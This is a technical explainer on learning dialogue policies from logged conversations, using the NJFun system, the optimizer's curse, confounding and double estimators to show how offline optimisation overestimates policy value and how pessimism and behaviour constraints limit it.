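# Learning Dialogue Policies from Logged Conversations: How Optimisation Exploits Estimation Error, and How Pessimism Limits It

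## How a dialogue policy is learned from logged conversations

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, by voice or in writing, usually to complete a task such as finding a train or sorting out a bill. At each turn it chooses what to do next, such as asking an open or narrow question, checking that it heard correctly, presenting a result or ending the call. The rule that picks the next step from the state of the conversation is the system's *policy*. Developers long wrote policies by hand. In 1997 Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed learning them with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing sequences of actions to maximise total reward. *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Frampton and Lemon, 2009) surveys the decade of work that followed.

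A dialogue policy can be learned from conversations that have already taken place. An organisation that runs a telephone line or a chat window often keeps records, called *logged data*, of what its system did, what users replied and how each conversation turned out. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the system's actions in those conversations, whether an older program or a human agent. *Offline policy optimisation* means improving a policy from logged data only, with no new conversations during learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the wider field in the same way, as learning from previously collected data without collecting more.

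A log records how users reacted only to the actions that the behaviour policy took. A learner has to use this limited set of examples to estimate how users would react to other actions, and it then selects the actions with the best estimates. An action can have a high estimate because it works well or because of *estimation error*, the difference between an estimated probability, reward or value and the true one. A policy that favours actions with overestimated values can do worse than its developers expected, and even worse than the policy it replaces.

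### NJFun

Around 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs built NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes the system and its training in enough detail to follow every step. To search its database properly, NJFun needed the type of activity, the town and the time of day, such as a wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. Its speech recogniser often got these wrong. When one caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope, the recogniser's output included "zoo", and NJFun asked whether the caller wanted to go to a zoo.

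Two design questions had no agreed answer. The first was how much initiative to give the caller. The greeting "How may I help you?" lets the caller give all three attributes at once, but it makes speech recognition harder because the caller may say almost anything. Asking for an activity, with the recogniser restricted to activity names, is safer but slower. The second question was whether to confirm what the caller said. Asking "Did you say you want to go in the morning?" catches errors but adds a turn, and some callers like the reassurance while others don't need it. Singh and colleagues used learning to answer both questions and settled everything else by hand.

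The *state* is the summary of the conversation so far on which the policy acts. A complete recording would lose nothing, but hardly any two recordings are alike, and a learner that never meets the same state twice has nothing to count. So the designers boiled each conversation down to seven features:

- whether the system has greeted the caller
- which attribute it is working on
- how confident the recogniser is in the value it heard, or whether the caller has confirmed or rejected that value
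- whether the system has a value for the attribute at all
- how many times it has asked
- which kind of grammar the recogniser last used, restrictive or not
- whether there was trouble with earlier attributes

Only 62 combinations of these features can occur in a call. The running system recorded 14 variables, since it had to store which town the caller had named, but the learner used only the seven features.

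An *action* is what the system does in a state. The designers fixed the action in 20 of the 62 states. In each of the other 42, they let the system choose between a more open and a more restrictive way of asking, or between confirming and not confirming. This gives 2<sup>42</sup> different policies, about 4.4 trillion.

A *transition* is one step of the dialogue, from a state and an action to the next state. The *reward* is a number that measures how well things went. In NJFun it was zero until the end of the call, then +1 if the system had searched the database with exactly the activity, town and time the caller was after, and −1 otherwise. The experimenters could score calls this strictly because they had given callers written tasks. Commercial logs seldom record what the caller wanted, so "task completed" in such a log is a rougher measure of success.

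States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The Lambertville call passed through five states. In the first, NJFun opened with the broad greeting, and the recogniser picked up all three attributes with high confidence. In the second, NJFun chose not to confirm the activity. It confirmed the town in the third state and the time in the fourth, then read out a winery in the fifth and received a reward of +1.

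### From recorded calls to a policy

Finding out which of two actions works better in a state requires calls in which the system tried each of them. The training version of NJFun therefore used a random behaviour policy, choosing between the actions with equal probability in each of the 42 states. The prompts needed careful wording so that any sequence of random choices would produce a conversation that made sense to the caller and could still complete the task.

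Fifty-four AT&T employees with no part in the project called the system to carry out six tasks each, which gave 311 complete dialogues. NJFun used the narrow greeting 155 times and the broad one 156 times. The logs contained fewer examples of choices later in the call. When NJFun had to ask for the town after earlier trouble, it asked 93 narrow questions and 72 open ones. When there had been no earlier trouble, it asked 36 narrow questions and 48 open ones. Eight states, all near the end of a dialogue, had fewer than ten visits. *Coverage* is how well logged data contain the states and actions that a new policy would visit. NJFun's coverage was very good by the standards of the field.

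The next step turns the logs into a model of the callers. Singh and colleagues estimated each transition probability as a ratio of counts:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the system took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that state $s'$ came next. As an example with invented counts, suppose NJFun used the broad greeting in 150 calls. The recogniser then identified an activity with high confidence in 60 calls, medium confidence in 45 and low confidence in 30, and identified none in 15. The estimated probability of moving from the start to "activity known, high confidence" is 60/150, or 0.4, and the probabilities for the other three next states are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

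A ratio does not show how many observations it is based on. In *Estimating the Reliability of MDP Policies*, Tetreault, Bohus and Litman (2007) give the example of one action that a system took ten times, with three, two and five transitions to three different states, and another that it took a thousand times, with 300, 200 and 500. The estimated probabilities are the same for both actions, but the standard error of the first probability, 0.3, is about 0.14 with ten observations and about 0.014 with a thousand. The later steps of the NJFun method do not use this difference.

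With the model in hand, the learner can value actions. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total future reward after taking that action and then following a given policy. If the policy afterwards is the best one available in the model, the Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward in the logs. The sum adds up the values of all possible next states, each weighted by its estimated probability. We take the maximum because we assume that the system will also choose its best action in the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, points out that a value below 1 encourages shorter dialogues and can represent users who hang up at any moment with probability $1-\gamma$.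 For NJFun, the learned policy hardly depended on $\gamma$, so the researchers set it to 1.

To continue the invented example, suppose the best Q-values in the four states after the broad greeting are 0.5, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. There is no immediate reward, so the greeting's Q-value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16. If the narrow greeting's Q-value is 0.10, the policy will use the broad one. But if nine of the 60 best calls had ended with no activity recognised instead, the broad greeting's Q-value would have been 0.094, and the policy would have used the narrow one.

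The four successor values are defined by the same equation, so the definition is circular. *Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with arbitrary Q-values, such as all zeros. It computes the right-hand side for every state and action, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats. The rewards come at the ends of the dialogues, and each round carries their effect one step further back towards the greeting. The procedure stops when a round changes the values by less than a set threshold, and the policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In a few NJFun states the two actions had equal Q-values, and the deployed system continued to choose between them at random.

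This procedure can evaluate many policies from few calls. The older method was to build a system for each candidate policy and test it on its own group of callers, which limits an experiment to a handful of candidates. With an estimated MDP, every visit to a state provides data about all the policies that pass through that state. Only 12 of the 311 training calls agreed at every choice with the policy the researchers later deployed.

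Litman, Kearns and colleagues (2000) describe the learned policy in *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*. The policy opened with the broad greeting. If it had to ask again for the activity, it switched to a narrow question, but for the town it generally used a directive question that still allowed extra information. It mostly confirmed values with low recognition confidence, and the confidence level at which it stopped confirming differed between attributes. The researchers said they would not have predicted this shift from open to narrower questions.

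### The trial with new callers

Twenty-one other employees then carried out the same six tasks with the learned policy, in 124 complete dialogues. The completion rate rose from 52% in training to 64%, and the mean reward rose from 0.048 to 0.274 on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Results also improved on two other, more lenient measures that the policy had not been trained on. One gave partial credit for incomplete searches and the other approximated recognition accuracy, with p-values of 0.029 and 0.038.

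None of the callers' five subjective ratings changed significantly. The average answer to whether they would use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. Fewer people gave very good or very bad marks to the new system than to the old one, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. The gain in completion was uneven. On the last four of the six tasks, when callers had some practice, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that was not statistically significant but would matter to a service whose callers mostly call only once.

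Frampton and Lemon credit this work with the first significant evidence that a learned policy can perform well with real users. They also object that the baseline was random choice, when a good handcrafted policy would have been a harder test, and that the learner had few choices in a small state space. Singh and colleagues had anticipated the objection about the baseline, noting that neither the literature nor their own team agreed on the best handcrafted policy. They used the random training calls to score five standard ones. The learned policy beat four of them at or near the 0.05 significance level. Its difference from the fifth, which always asks open questions and always confirms, was not significant (p = 0.30), and the two averages came from only 12 and 11 calls. The trial is decent evidence that the learned policy beat random choice, but it leaves open whether the policy beat a sensible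 handcrafted one.

### Predicted and realised value

The researchers tested whether their MDP was a good model of callers or they had merely been lucky. They generated 1,000 random policies and estimated each one's value both from the MDP and by averaging the rewards of the training calls consistent with that policy. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.31. Among the 369 policies with the most matching calls, where the averages are less noisy, the correlation was 0.5. The best-fitting line through all 1,000 pairs had a slope of 0.953 and an intercept of 0.067, close to the 1 and 0 expected of a perfect model. The model was therefore informative, and it did not generally overestimate the value of randomly generated policies.

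However, that check used the same 311 calls on both sides, and it covered policies that nobody had selected for their high estimates. The learned policy had the highest estimate of all, a mean reward of 0.534 under the MDP.

| | Mean reward | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, 311 training calls | 0.048 | 52% |
| Learned policy, value in the estimated MDP | 0.534 | 77% |
| Learned policy, 124 calls by new users | 0.274 | 64% |

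With rewards of +1 and −1, a mean reward of $m$ corresponds to a completion rate of $(1+m)/2$, which gives the 77%. The model predicted a gain of 0.486 over random choice, but the gain with new callers was 0.226, a little under half of that. Singh and colleagues print the predicted and observed mean rewards, 0.534 and 0.274, in separate tables and do not comment on the difference there or in their two conference papers on the same trial. The comparison and the following attempt to explain it are this report's own.

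One likely contributor is maximisation bias, the overestimate that results from choosing the option with the highest noisy estimate. Value iteration used the same counts to choose the policy and to estimate its value. The policy therefore tended to include actions that had done better in the training calls by chance, which made its predicted value too high.

Chance in the test calls could also easily explain part of the gap between the predicted and measured reward. If the 124 calls were independent, the standard error of their mean reward would be about 0.09, and the prediction would be three standard errors above the result. The real standard error is somewhat larger because each person made about six calls, but chance in the test alone is still unlikely to explain the whole gap.

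The callers were also different people. The two groups were balanced for gender, English as a first language and experience with spoken dialogue systems, and later analysis found that none of these had a significant effect on performance. With 21 people in the test group, a few whose voices the recogniser handled badly would still lower the average.

Finally, the state omits some information about the conversation, which is why Singh, Kearns and colleagues (2000), in *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*, call their MDP "at best an approximation". For example, the seven features can give the same state after either greeting when NJFun has the activity, has had no trouble and now needs the town. Callers who heard the narrow greeting have not yet been asked for a town, while those who heard the broad greeting either left it out or named one that the recogniser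 missed. The two groups may well respond differently to the next question, but the counts pool them. The learned policy always opens with the broad greeting, so it meets only the second group but uses probabilities estimated partly from the first.

Maximisation bias pushes predictions upwards. The other causes could have raised or lowered the result, and if they were at work, they happened to lower it. One trial isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed to the gap. Running the random policy again alongside the learned one, with callers from the same new group, would at least have shown whether that group was harder to serve.

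### Logs without random choice

The shortfall appeared under conditions that favour the method: two sensible actions per state, a small state space, and actions chosen at random. In most logs, a system or human agents chose the actions that seemed best. If the behaviour policy never took an action in a state, both counts in the ratio are zero and the data give no estimate. Singh and colleagues also note that one cannot expect to know an action's value in a state without trying it there.

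Even when the log contains both actions, a comparison between them can be misleading. For example, human agents might read back the caller's details mainly when the line is bad, and bad lines also cause calls to fail. If the log does not record line quality, calls with a confirmation will fail more often than calls without one, and a learner will estimate that confirming does harm. If the agents had chosen at random when to confirm, good and bad lines would have been split about equally between the two groups. Logging more calls of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

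Tetreault and colleagues used logs of this less convenient type, from 100 dialogues of roughly 50 turns each between 20 students and a spoken tutoring system with a fixed policy. The learned policy could choose among four actions: a question with a short answer, a question that needed a longer one, both together, or a hint with no question. A dialogue earned +100 if the student was in the half of the group that learned more, and −100 otherwise. Under one model, whose state recorded whether the student's last answer was correct and how certain the student seemed, the best policy had an expected reward of 31.92.

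To test that figure's reliability, the researchers drew 1,000 alternative sets of transition probabilities, each plausible given the counts, and valued the same policy under each. The middle 95% of the results ran from −5.31 to 60.48, so the policy might be quite good or have a slightly negative value. A model that also recorded whether the tutor was repeating a concept did better, at 42.56 with an interval from 28.37 to 59.29. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from small counts, not the circumstances that the state omits or the fact that the policy was chosen because it scored best on those same counts.

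Counting becomes impractical when there are many possible states and actions. NJFun chose among *dialogue acts*, abstract moves such as "confirm the town" that a fixed template puts into words. An action can also be a whole utterance. In *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trains a language model on logged conversations led by experts, the state is the entire conversation history and the action is a structured utterance. For a language model, an action can also be a single token, which is a word or part of a word. *DiPS* (2026) uses coarser actions. At each turn, its policy selects one of several persuasion styles, and a language model writes the reply in that style. Conversation histories almost never repeat, so *DiPS* trains a neural network on logged dialogues to estimate Q-values from an encoding of the recent conversation. Such a network returns a number for any state and action, including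 combinations that appear in no log and that a table of counts would leave empty.

Developers could avoid much of this by letting the system experiment on live users, and Paek saw promise in that because a policy learned offline is optimal only with respect to the data it came from. But Frampton and Lemon note that dialogues with real people take time and sometimes cost money, and that people can't be expected to tolerate a system that tries every action in every state, when many or most of those actions would be unreasonable. NJFun could explore because its designers had removed the unreasonable actions beforehand and its callers were colleagues with made-up tasks. With paying customers, failed experiments do little harm to the model but a good deal to the product around it, according to the blog post *is rl a good fit for dialogue* (2022). Developers can use simulated users instead, though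 a simulator has to be learned from data too. For a task such as medical diagnosis, an example given in *Grounded in Reality*, developers cannot try out questions on patients to see what follows, so they have to learn from the experts' recorded conversations.

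## Why optimisation selects overestimated actions

Maximisation bias, which probably inflated NJFun's forecast, is strongest when some actions have few examples in the log.

Suppose that a system can take eleven actions in a certain state. The log contains 200 tries of one of them, "confirm", which truly succeeds 70% of the time. It also contains five tries each of ten rare actions, which truly succeed 60% of the time. The system should confirm. With 200 tries, the logged rate for "confirm" will almost certainly lie between 60% and 80%. Five tries are far less reliable. The chance that a given rare action succeeds at least four times out of five is

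$$5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.337$$

The chance that none of the ten rare actions has a logged rate of 80% or 100% is $(1-0.337)^{10}$, or about 0.016. In the other 98% of cases, at least one does, and the learner ranks it above "confirm". In more than half of all cases, at least one rare action has a logged rate of 100%.

Averaged over all possible logs, the learner predicts a success rate of about 91% for the action it picks, but that action succeeds only about 60% of the time. The best available action, "confirm", succeeds 70% of the time, so 21 points of the gap are predicted success that no action could achieve. The other ten points are success that callers lose because the learner doesn't always pick "confirm".

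Each estimate is unbiased. If the developers collected the log many times, each rare action's estimated rate would average 60%. The bias arises only when the learner picks the action with the highest estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

The general result needs one line of algebra, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out for students. Let $v_i$ be the true value of action $i$ and $\hat v_i$ an unbiased estimate of it, so that $\mathbb E[\hat v_i]=v_i$. Let $j$ be the action that is truly best. Whatever the data, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $j$, so

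$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_i \hat v_i\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[\hat v_j]\;=\;v_j\;=\;\max_i v_i$$

The chosen action's true value can't exceed $v_j$. On average, then, the prediction for the chosen action is at least as high as what the action delivers. The two sides are equal only if the truly best action always has the highest estimate, as van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves. He also gives an upper limit on the overestimate for $M$ independent estimates:

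$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_i \hat v_i\Big]-\max_i v_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(\hat v_i)}$$

In the example, the ten rare actions contribute 0.48 to the sum of variances and "confirm" contributes 0.001. The limit is loose (0.66, when the actual overestimate is 0.21), but it shows that the overestimate comes mainly from the rare actions.

Economists and statisticians have rediscovered this bias several times. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it that name and studied organisations that rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. If three options have the same true value and independent, normally distributed estimates, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average excess rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

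The error is largest when the options are equally good, though a wrong choice then does no harm. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the original figure was 0.22. After a reader queried the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised it to 0.54 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. In that case the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still expects too much from it.

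Errors shared by all actions do less damage. If callers in the logged week happened to speak unusually clearly, every action's estimated success rate would rise together and the ranking would stay the same. The curse comes from errors that differ between actions, which arise when each action's success rate is estimated from its own small sample.

Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, giving the prior more weight where the data are thin. Suppose the developers add 20 imaginary tries, 12 of them successful, to every action's record. A rare action with five successes out of five then scores 17/25, or 68%. "Confirm", with 140 successes out of 200, scores 152/220, or 69%, and ranks higher. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior. In dialogue it might come from similar states or an earlier system, but with a generous prior the rare actions would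 rank first again. Lower confidence bounds also account for the number of tries, by subtracting a margin for uncertainty.

### Bias in a model estimated from counts

A dialogue policy usually involves many linked choices, and the values come from an estimated MDP. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) studied this case with the same ratio of counts that NJFun used. Their data came from a mail-order clothing company with 1.72 million customers. Every two or three weeks, the company chose whether to send each customer a catalogue. The state recorded how recently the customer had bought something, how many items they had bought and their average price, which gave 64 combinations. The reward was profit.

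The researchers treated the model built from all the data as the truth, then estimated the value of the company's existing mailing policy from 250 separate subsamples. The estimates averaged $28.65 per customer against a true value of $28.54, a difference well within chance. Individual estimates were off by a dollar or so in either direction, but they were not consistently too high.

That changed when the researchers computed the best policy from 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and then valued the same policy on the remaining 99%. The value predicted from the 1% was too high by an average of roughly $2.10, or 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. The true optimum beats the company's existing policy by only about $5, so the overestimate was around two-fifths of the largest possible improvement. This happened even with two actions per state and far more data than any dialogue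 experiment described so far. Purchases are rare and vary widely in size, which helps explain why the estimates were still so noisy with this many observations.

The errors inflated the forecast and also made the policy worse. With 20% of the data, the prediction was about 1.6% too high, and the policy earned about 0.9% less than the true optimum. Mannor and colleagues could correct the forecast by evaluating the policy on separate data. They had no general way to recover the lost profit, and doubted that one exists, because the sample lacks the information needed to choose a better policy.

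### How the error reaches earlier turns

Each update in value iteration, called a *backup*, takes the maximum estimated value over the next state's actions, so it passes on any overestimate in that maximum.

Suppose the state with eleven actions comes late in the conversation. One turn earlier, the system can either ask a question that always leads to this state or send the caller to a menu that succeeds 75% of the time. The log contains thousands of examples of the menu, so the menu's estimate is accurate. The menu is the better choice, since nothing after the question succeeds more than 70% of the time. But the backup gives the question the highest estimate among the later actions, which is 80% or 100% in 98% of cases. The learner then chooses the question, and callers' chance of success falls from 75% to about 60%.

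The learner can misestimate the value of asking the question even if it predicts the next state perfectly. The new policy also sends every caller to the state where the learner's estimates are worst, whereas the old policy may have sent only a few there.

Repeated backups can turn small errors into large ones. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), demonstrates this with roulette and Q-learning, a method that updates Q-values from individual transitions without building a model first. The player has 170 ways to bet a dollar, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and one action that ends the game and is worth nothing. Every bet leads back to the same state, so the state's estimated value is used in its own update. If each backup adds an error $e$, the total error grows towards $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20e$ with the experiment's discount factor of 0.95. After 100,000 updates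 of every action, Q-learning with one learning rate valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With another learning rate, the estimate was about $9.60, still high enough that a player who followed it would never stop betting. A dialogue system that can repeat a question has similar loops, although its dialogues do end.

### Where the new policy meets the errors

One equation accounts for the whole gap between the predicted and true value of a policy. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true expected reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ the value under the estimated model. Each satisfies the value equation from the previous section, one with the true rewards $R$ and probabilities $P$ and the other with the estimates $\hat R$ and $\hat P$. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

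$$\hat V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s)=\delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[\hat V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the error that the model makes in this one step:

$$\delta(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V^\pi(s')$$

The gap at one state is therefore the local error plus the average gap at the next state. Applying the same equation to the next state, then to the one after, and so on to the end of the dialogue gives

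$$\hat V^\pi(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

Here $s_0$ is the opening state. The weight $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per conversation that the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with real users, with later turns given less weight if $\gamma$ is below 1. Mannor and colleagues use the same algebra to expand the error in an estimated MDP.

The equation for $\delta$ shows that some mistakes about users are harmless. If the model moves 10% of the probability from one next state to another of equal predicted value, $\delta$ does not change, but if it moves that 10% from a state valued at 0.2 to one valued at 0.9, $\delta$ increases by 0.07 (with no discounting).

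Because of these weights, a model can be accurate on the logs and wrong for the new policy. In the eleven-action example, each rare action makes up five of the 250 logged tries, or 2%. Suppose one of them succeeded five times out of five, so that $\delta$ is 0.4, and every conversation passes through this state once. For the behaviour policy, this error contributes 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008, to the gap between predicted and true value, which would barely show up in a test on more conversations from the old system. For the new policy, which takes the action every time, the same error contributes 0.4 because its weight is fifty times larger.

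NJFun fits this pattern. Its model was roughly right on average for random policies but predicted about twice the reward that the learned policy earned. Optimisation makes this pattern likely because it selects policies with a high $\hat V^\pi$, and a policy's $\hat V^\pi$ can be high because the policy chooses actions with positive $\delta$.

Theorists measure the mismatch with a *concentrability coefficient*, which compares how often state-action pairs occur under the new policy with how often they appear in the log. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of formal guarantees, the learner needs more data when the coefficient is large, even if the problem is otherwise simple. If the coefficient is infinite, because the new policy reaches a state-action pair that never appears in the log, no amount of logged data can guarantee an improvement without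 further assumptions.

### Optimism with and without exploration

A learner that can hold new conversations can correct the overestimate. Suppose it tries the rare action with the perfect record 20 more times and gets the expected 12 successes. The action's record is now 17 out of 25, or 68%, and the learner returns to "confirm". The 20 trials produced about two more failures than "confirm" would have. An offline learner picks the same action but never gets the new results, so its estimate stays at 100%. If the deployed policy handles 10,000 conversations, it produces about 1,000 more failures than "confirm" would have.

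Designers of systems that explore often want optimism, because an overestimate leads the learner to try the action, which corrects the estimate. An underestimate is harder to detect, since the learner avoids the action and gathers no evidence about it. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe overestimation in Q-learning as a built-in drive to explore. They argue that when the learner cannot collect new data, this drive makes it favour the parts of the conversation it has the least data on.

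Overestimation can still do harm when the learner is able to explore. The roulette learner kept receiving new outcomes for every bet, yet its value estimates were still far too high after 100,000 rounds. *Anti-Overestimation Dialogue Policy Learning for Task-Completion Dialogue System* (Tian, Yin and Moens, 2022) treats overestimation as a cause of unstable learning and wrong actions even in systems that practise on new dialogues. But overestimating an action at least leads an exploring learner to try it, which produces data that can correct the estimate.

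### What more logs would correct

Error from small samples is the easiest kind to fix. Longer logs from the same behaviour policy would eventually correct the error in the eleven-action example, but slowly, because each rare action gets only 2% of the tries. With a log ten times as long, each rare action would have about 50 tries, and the learner would still choose a worse action about half the time. With a log 40 times as long, it would do so about 2% of the time.

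If the behaviour policy never takes an action, the log will contain no examples of it, however many calls are recorded. In a table of counts, developers can at least see the empty cell. A function approximator, such as a neural network, fills the gap with an estimate based on other cases. Suppose the old system always read out one, two or three search results, and calls succeeded 50%, 60% and 70% of the time respectively. A straight line through these points predicts 100% success with six results, although callers may have forgotten the first by the time they hear the sixth. More calls with one to three results would make the line more precise but would not correct the prediction for six.

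This is extrapolation error, and it gets worse as the number of untried actions grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that taking a maximum can cause overestimation whenever action values are inaccurate, regardless of the source of the error. Mannor and colleagues could reasonably exclude untried actions, because a company that has tried both mailing and not mailing customers in every state has no untried actions left. But a language model that chooses each token from 20,000 options, like the one Jaques and colleagues trained, will always have some.

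Researchers used ordinary Q-learning to train a model on about 45,000 logged exchanges between people and chatbots. The model produced phrases that appeared nowhere in the data, such as "where did you say to me?" This fits the theory but is not a clean test of it, because the reward also favoured questions and the model had learned to ask little else. Part of the strange behaviour therefore came from the researchers' choice of reward.

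An omitted state variable causes a different problem. The previous section described NJFun callers who reach the same recorded state after different greetings. Suppose that an open question about the town works for 80% of callers who haven't yet had a chance to name one, and for 40% of those whose answer the recogniser has already missed. If the log contains equal numbers of each, the estimated success rate is 60%. Under a new policy that always uses the broad greeting, only the second group reaches this state, so the question works 40% of the time. A longer log would give the same 60% with a smaller margin of error.

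Here the developers can recover the missing fact because the system itself produced the greeting. Adding the greeting to the state would correct the estimate, but it would also divide the same calls among more states, and having fewer calls in each would increase the sampling error. The choice of state also determines whether the value-gap equation applies. If the next state depends on something outside the recorded state, there is no single true probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the model to estimate. Mannor and colleagues give the same caution about their results, which assume that the data come from a Markov process.

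*Confounding* occurs when the behaviour policy acted on information that the log lacks and that also affects the outcome. In the earlier example of human agents and bad telephone lines, suppose that half the lines are bad, and that agents confirm on 80% of bad lines and 20% of good ones:

| | Success on good lines | Success on bad lines | Success in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms | 90% | 60% | 66% |
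| Agent does not confirm | 85% | 50% | 78% |

Confirming helps on both kinds of line, but a learner that has no data on line quality will learn never to confirm and will predict 78% success. Its actual success rate will be 67.5%, the average of 85% on one kind of line and 50% on the other. This is worse than the 72% achieved by the agents it replaces, and always confirming would have achieved 75%. A longer log would not help, because the error does not come from rare actions or a small sample.

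Recording line quality would correct the estimate, as would random choices like NJFun's, which guard against confounding but not against omitted state.

### Choosing with one sample and valuing with another

A *double estimator* splits the data in two, using one part to find the action with the highest estimate and the other to value that action. Luck in the first part then cannot inflate the value. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* applies this to the Q-learning update by keeping two tables of Q-values that learn from separate experiences. To update one table, the algorithm uses that table to select the best action in the next state and takes the action's value from the other table. In the roulette experiment, this brought the estimates towards their true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning did.

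Suppose the learner in the eleven-action example chooses an action using three of the five tries of each rare action and half of those of "confirm", and keeps the rest to estimate the value of its choice. In 91% of cases, at least one rare action succeeds in all three tries used for choosing. Including the cases where "confirm" does badly by chance, the learner picks a rare action about 93% of the time. It now values its choice at about 61% on average, which matches the true average success rate. Splitting the data therefore removes the overestimate but hardly improves the policy.

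The correction does help with earlier turns. The question that led to this state looked better than the menu because its value was inflated to about 91%. Its corrected value of 61% is below the menu's 75%, so the learner chooses the menu, which is better for callers. But 61% is an average, and the estimate from a single log can still be misleading, because a rare action with two held-back tries has a 36% chance of succeeding in both. Using the held-back tries to choose again among the actions wouldn't solve this, since taking the maximum would then favour actions that were lucky in that sample too.

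Van Hasselt's method does not correct overestimation at the last decision of a dialogue, because there is no later maximum to correct. It ranks actions by the average of its two tables, so a rare action with five successes out of five still ranks above "confirm" there.

Double estimators also tend to underestimate the best value available, which here they put at 61% when "confirm" offers 70%. Van Hasselt therefore calls the method "not a full solution". In his 2013 paper, he adds that for most problems of interest no estimator of the maximum is unbiased in every case. He also shows that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of the samples, can have a larger downward bias than the simple maximum's upward bias. He criticises Mannor and colleagues for calling cross-validation unbiased, but the two sides are largely measuring different things, since Mannor and colleagues want the value of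 the policy they have chosen and van Hasselt wants the value of the best one.

Tian and colleagues propose a compromise for dialogue systems, a weighted average of the highest and lowest action values in the next state. The weight on the lowest value shrinks as training goes on. They report that this method matches or beats leading alternatives at booking cinema tickets, restaurants and taxis. Because their learner practises on new dialogues, these results are weak evidence about learning from a fixed log. In the version with a preset schedule, the formula also doesn't account for how often each action occurs, so it would treat five successes out of five like 500 out of 500.

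Splitting the log works only if the two parts have independent errors. This holds for sampling noise but not for extrapolation or confounding, which can produce the same error in both parts. Straight lines fitted to separate halves of the search-result calls would both predict about 100% success with six results, so each would seem to verify the other. Similarly, confirmation would appear to lower success by about 12 points in both halves of the human agents' log. Mannor and colleagues give the same warning about models that assume a particular functional form, because their errors recur in every subsample and remain after cross-validation.

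## Keeping the policy close to logged behaviour

A *behaviour constraint* is a rule or penalty that keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy, to stop the learner from choosing actions that rarely appear in the log. The tightest constraint is imitation, in which the new policy ignores rewards and takes the action that the behaviour policy would most probably have taken. With no constraint, the learner takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. Practical methods lie between these extremes, and most have a number that sets how far the new policy may move.

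### Flight bookings from eight systems

Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, tried reinforcement learning, supervised learning and a mixture of the two. They used 1,683 dialogues from the COMMUNICATOR corpus, in which people booked flights by talking to automated systems. The dialogues came from eight systems, each built by a different organisation.

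NJFun's designers let the learner choose between two sensible actions in each of 42 states, but here the learner could take almost any of 74 actions at any point. The state had 1,282 features, including which details the caller had given, which ones the system had confirmed and what each side had said so far. Counts could not give reliable estimates because 61% of the systems' turns took place in states that occurred only once in the data, so the researchers used a linear function. Each action has a weight for every feature, and its Q-value in a state is the sum of the weights of the features present. States that share features therefore share most of their estimate.

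The system received a reward of −1 for each action. At the end of the call, it received 100 if it had completed the task, another 100 if the caller believed it had, and up to 132 more based on the caller's questionnaire.

The researchers tested the policies on simulated callers trained on a different part of the corpus. A dialogue earned 25 points for each of four details the system obtained (the two cities, the date and the time) and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and it lost one point for each system action. The highest possible score was 197. Choosing actions at random scored −66, imitation scored 138.3, and the unconstrained policy scored 34.9.

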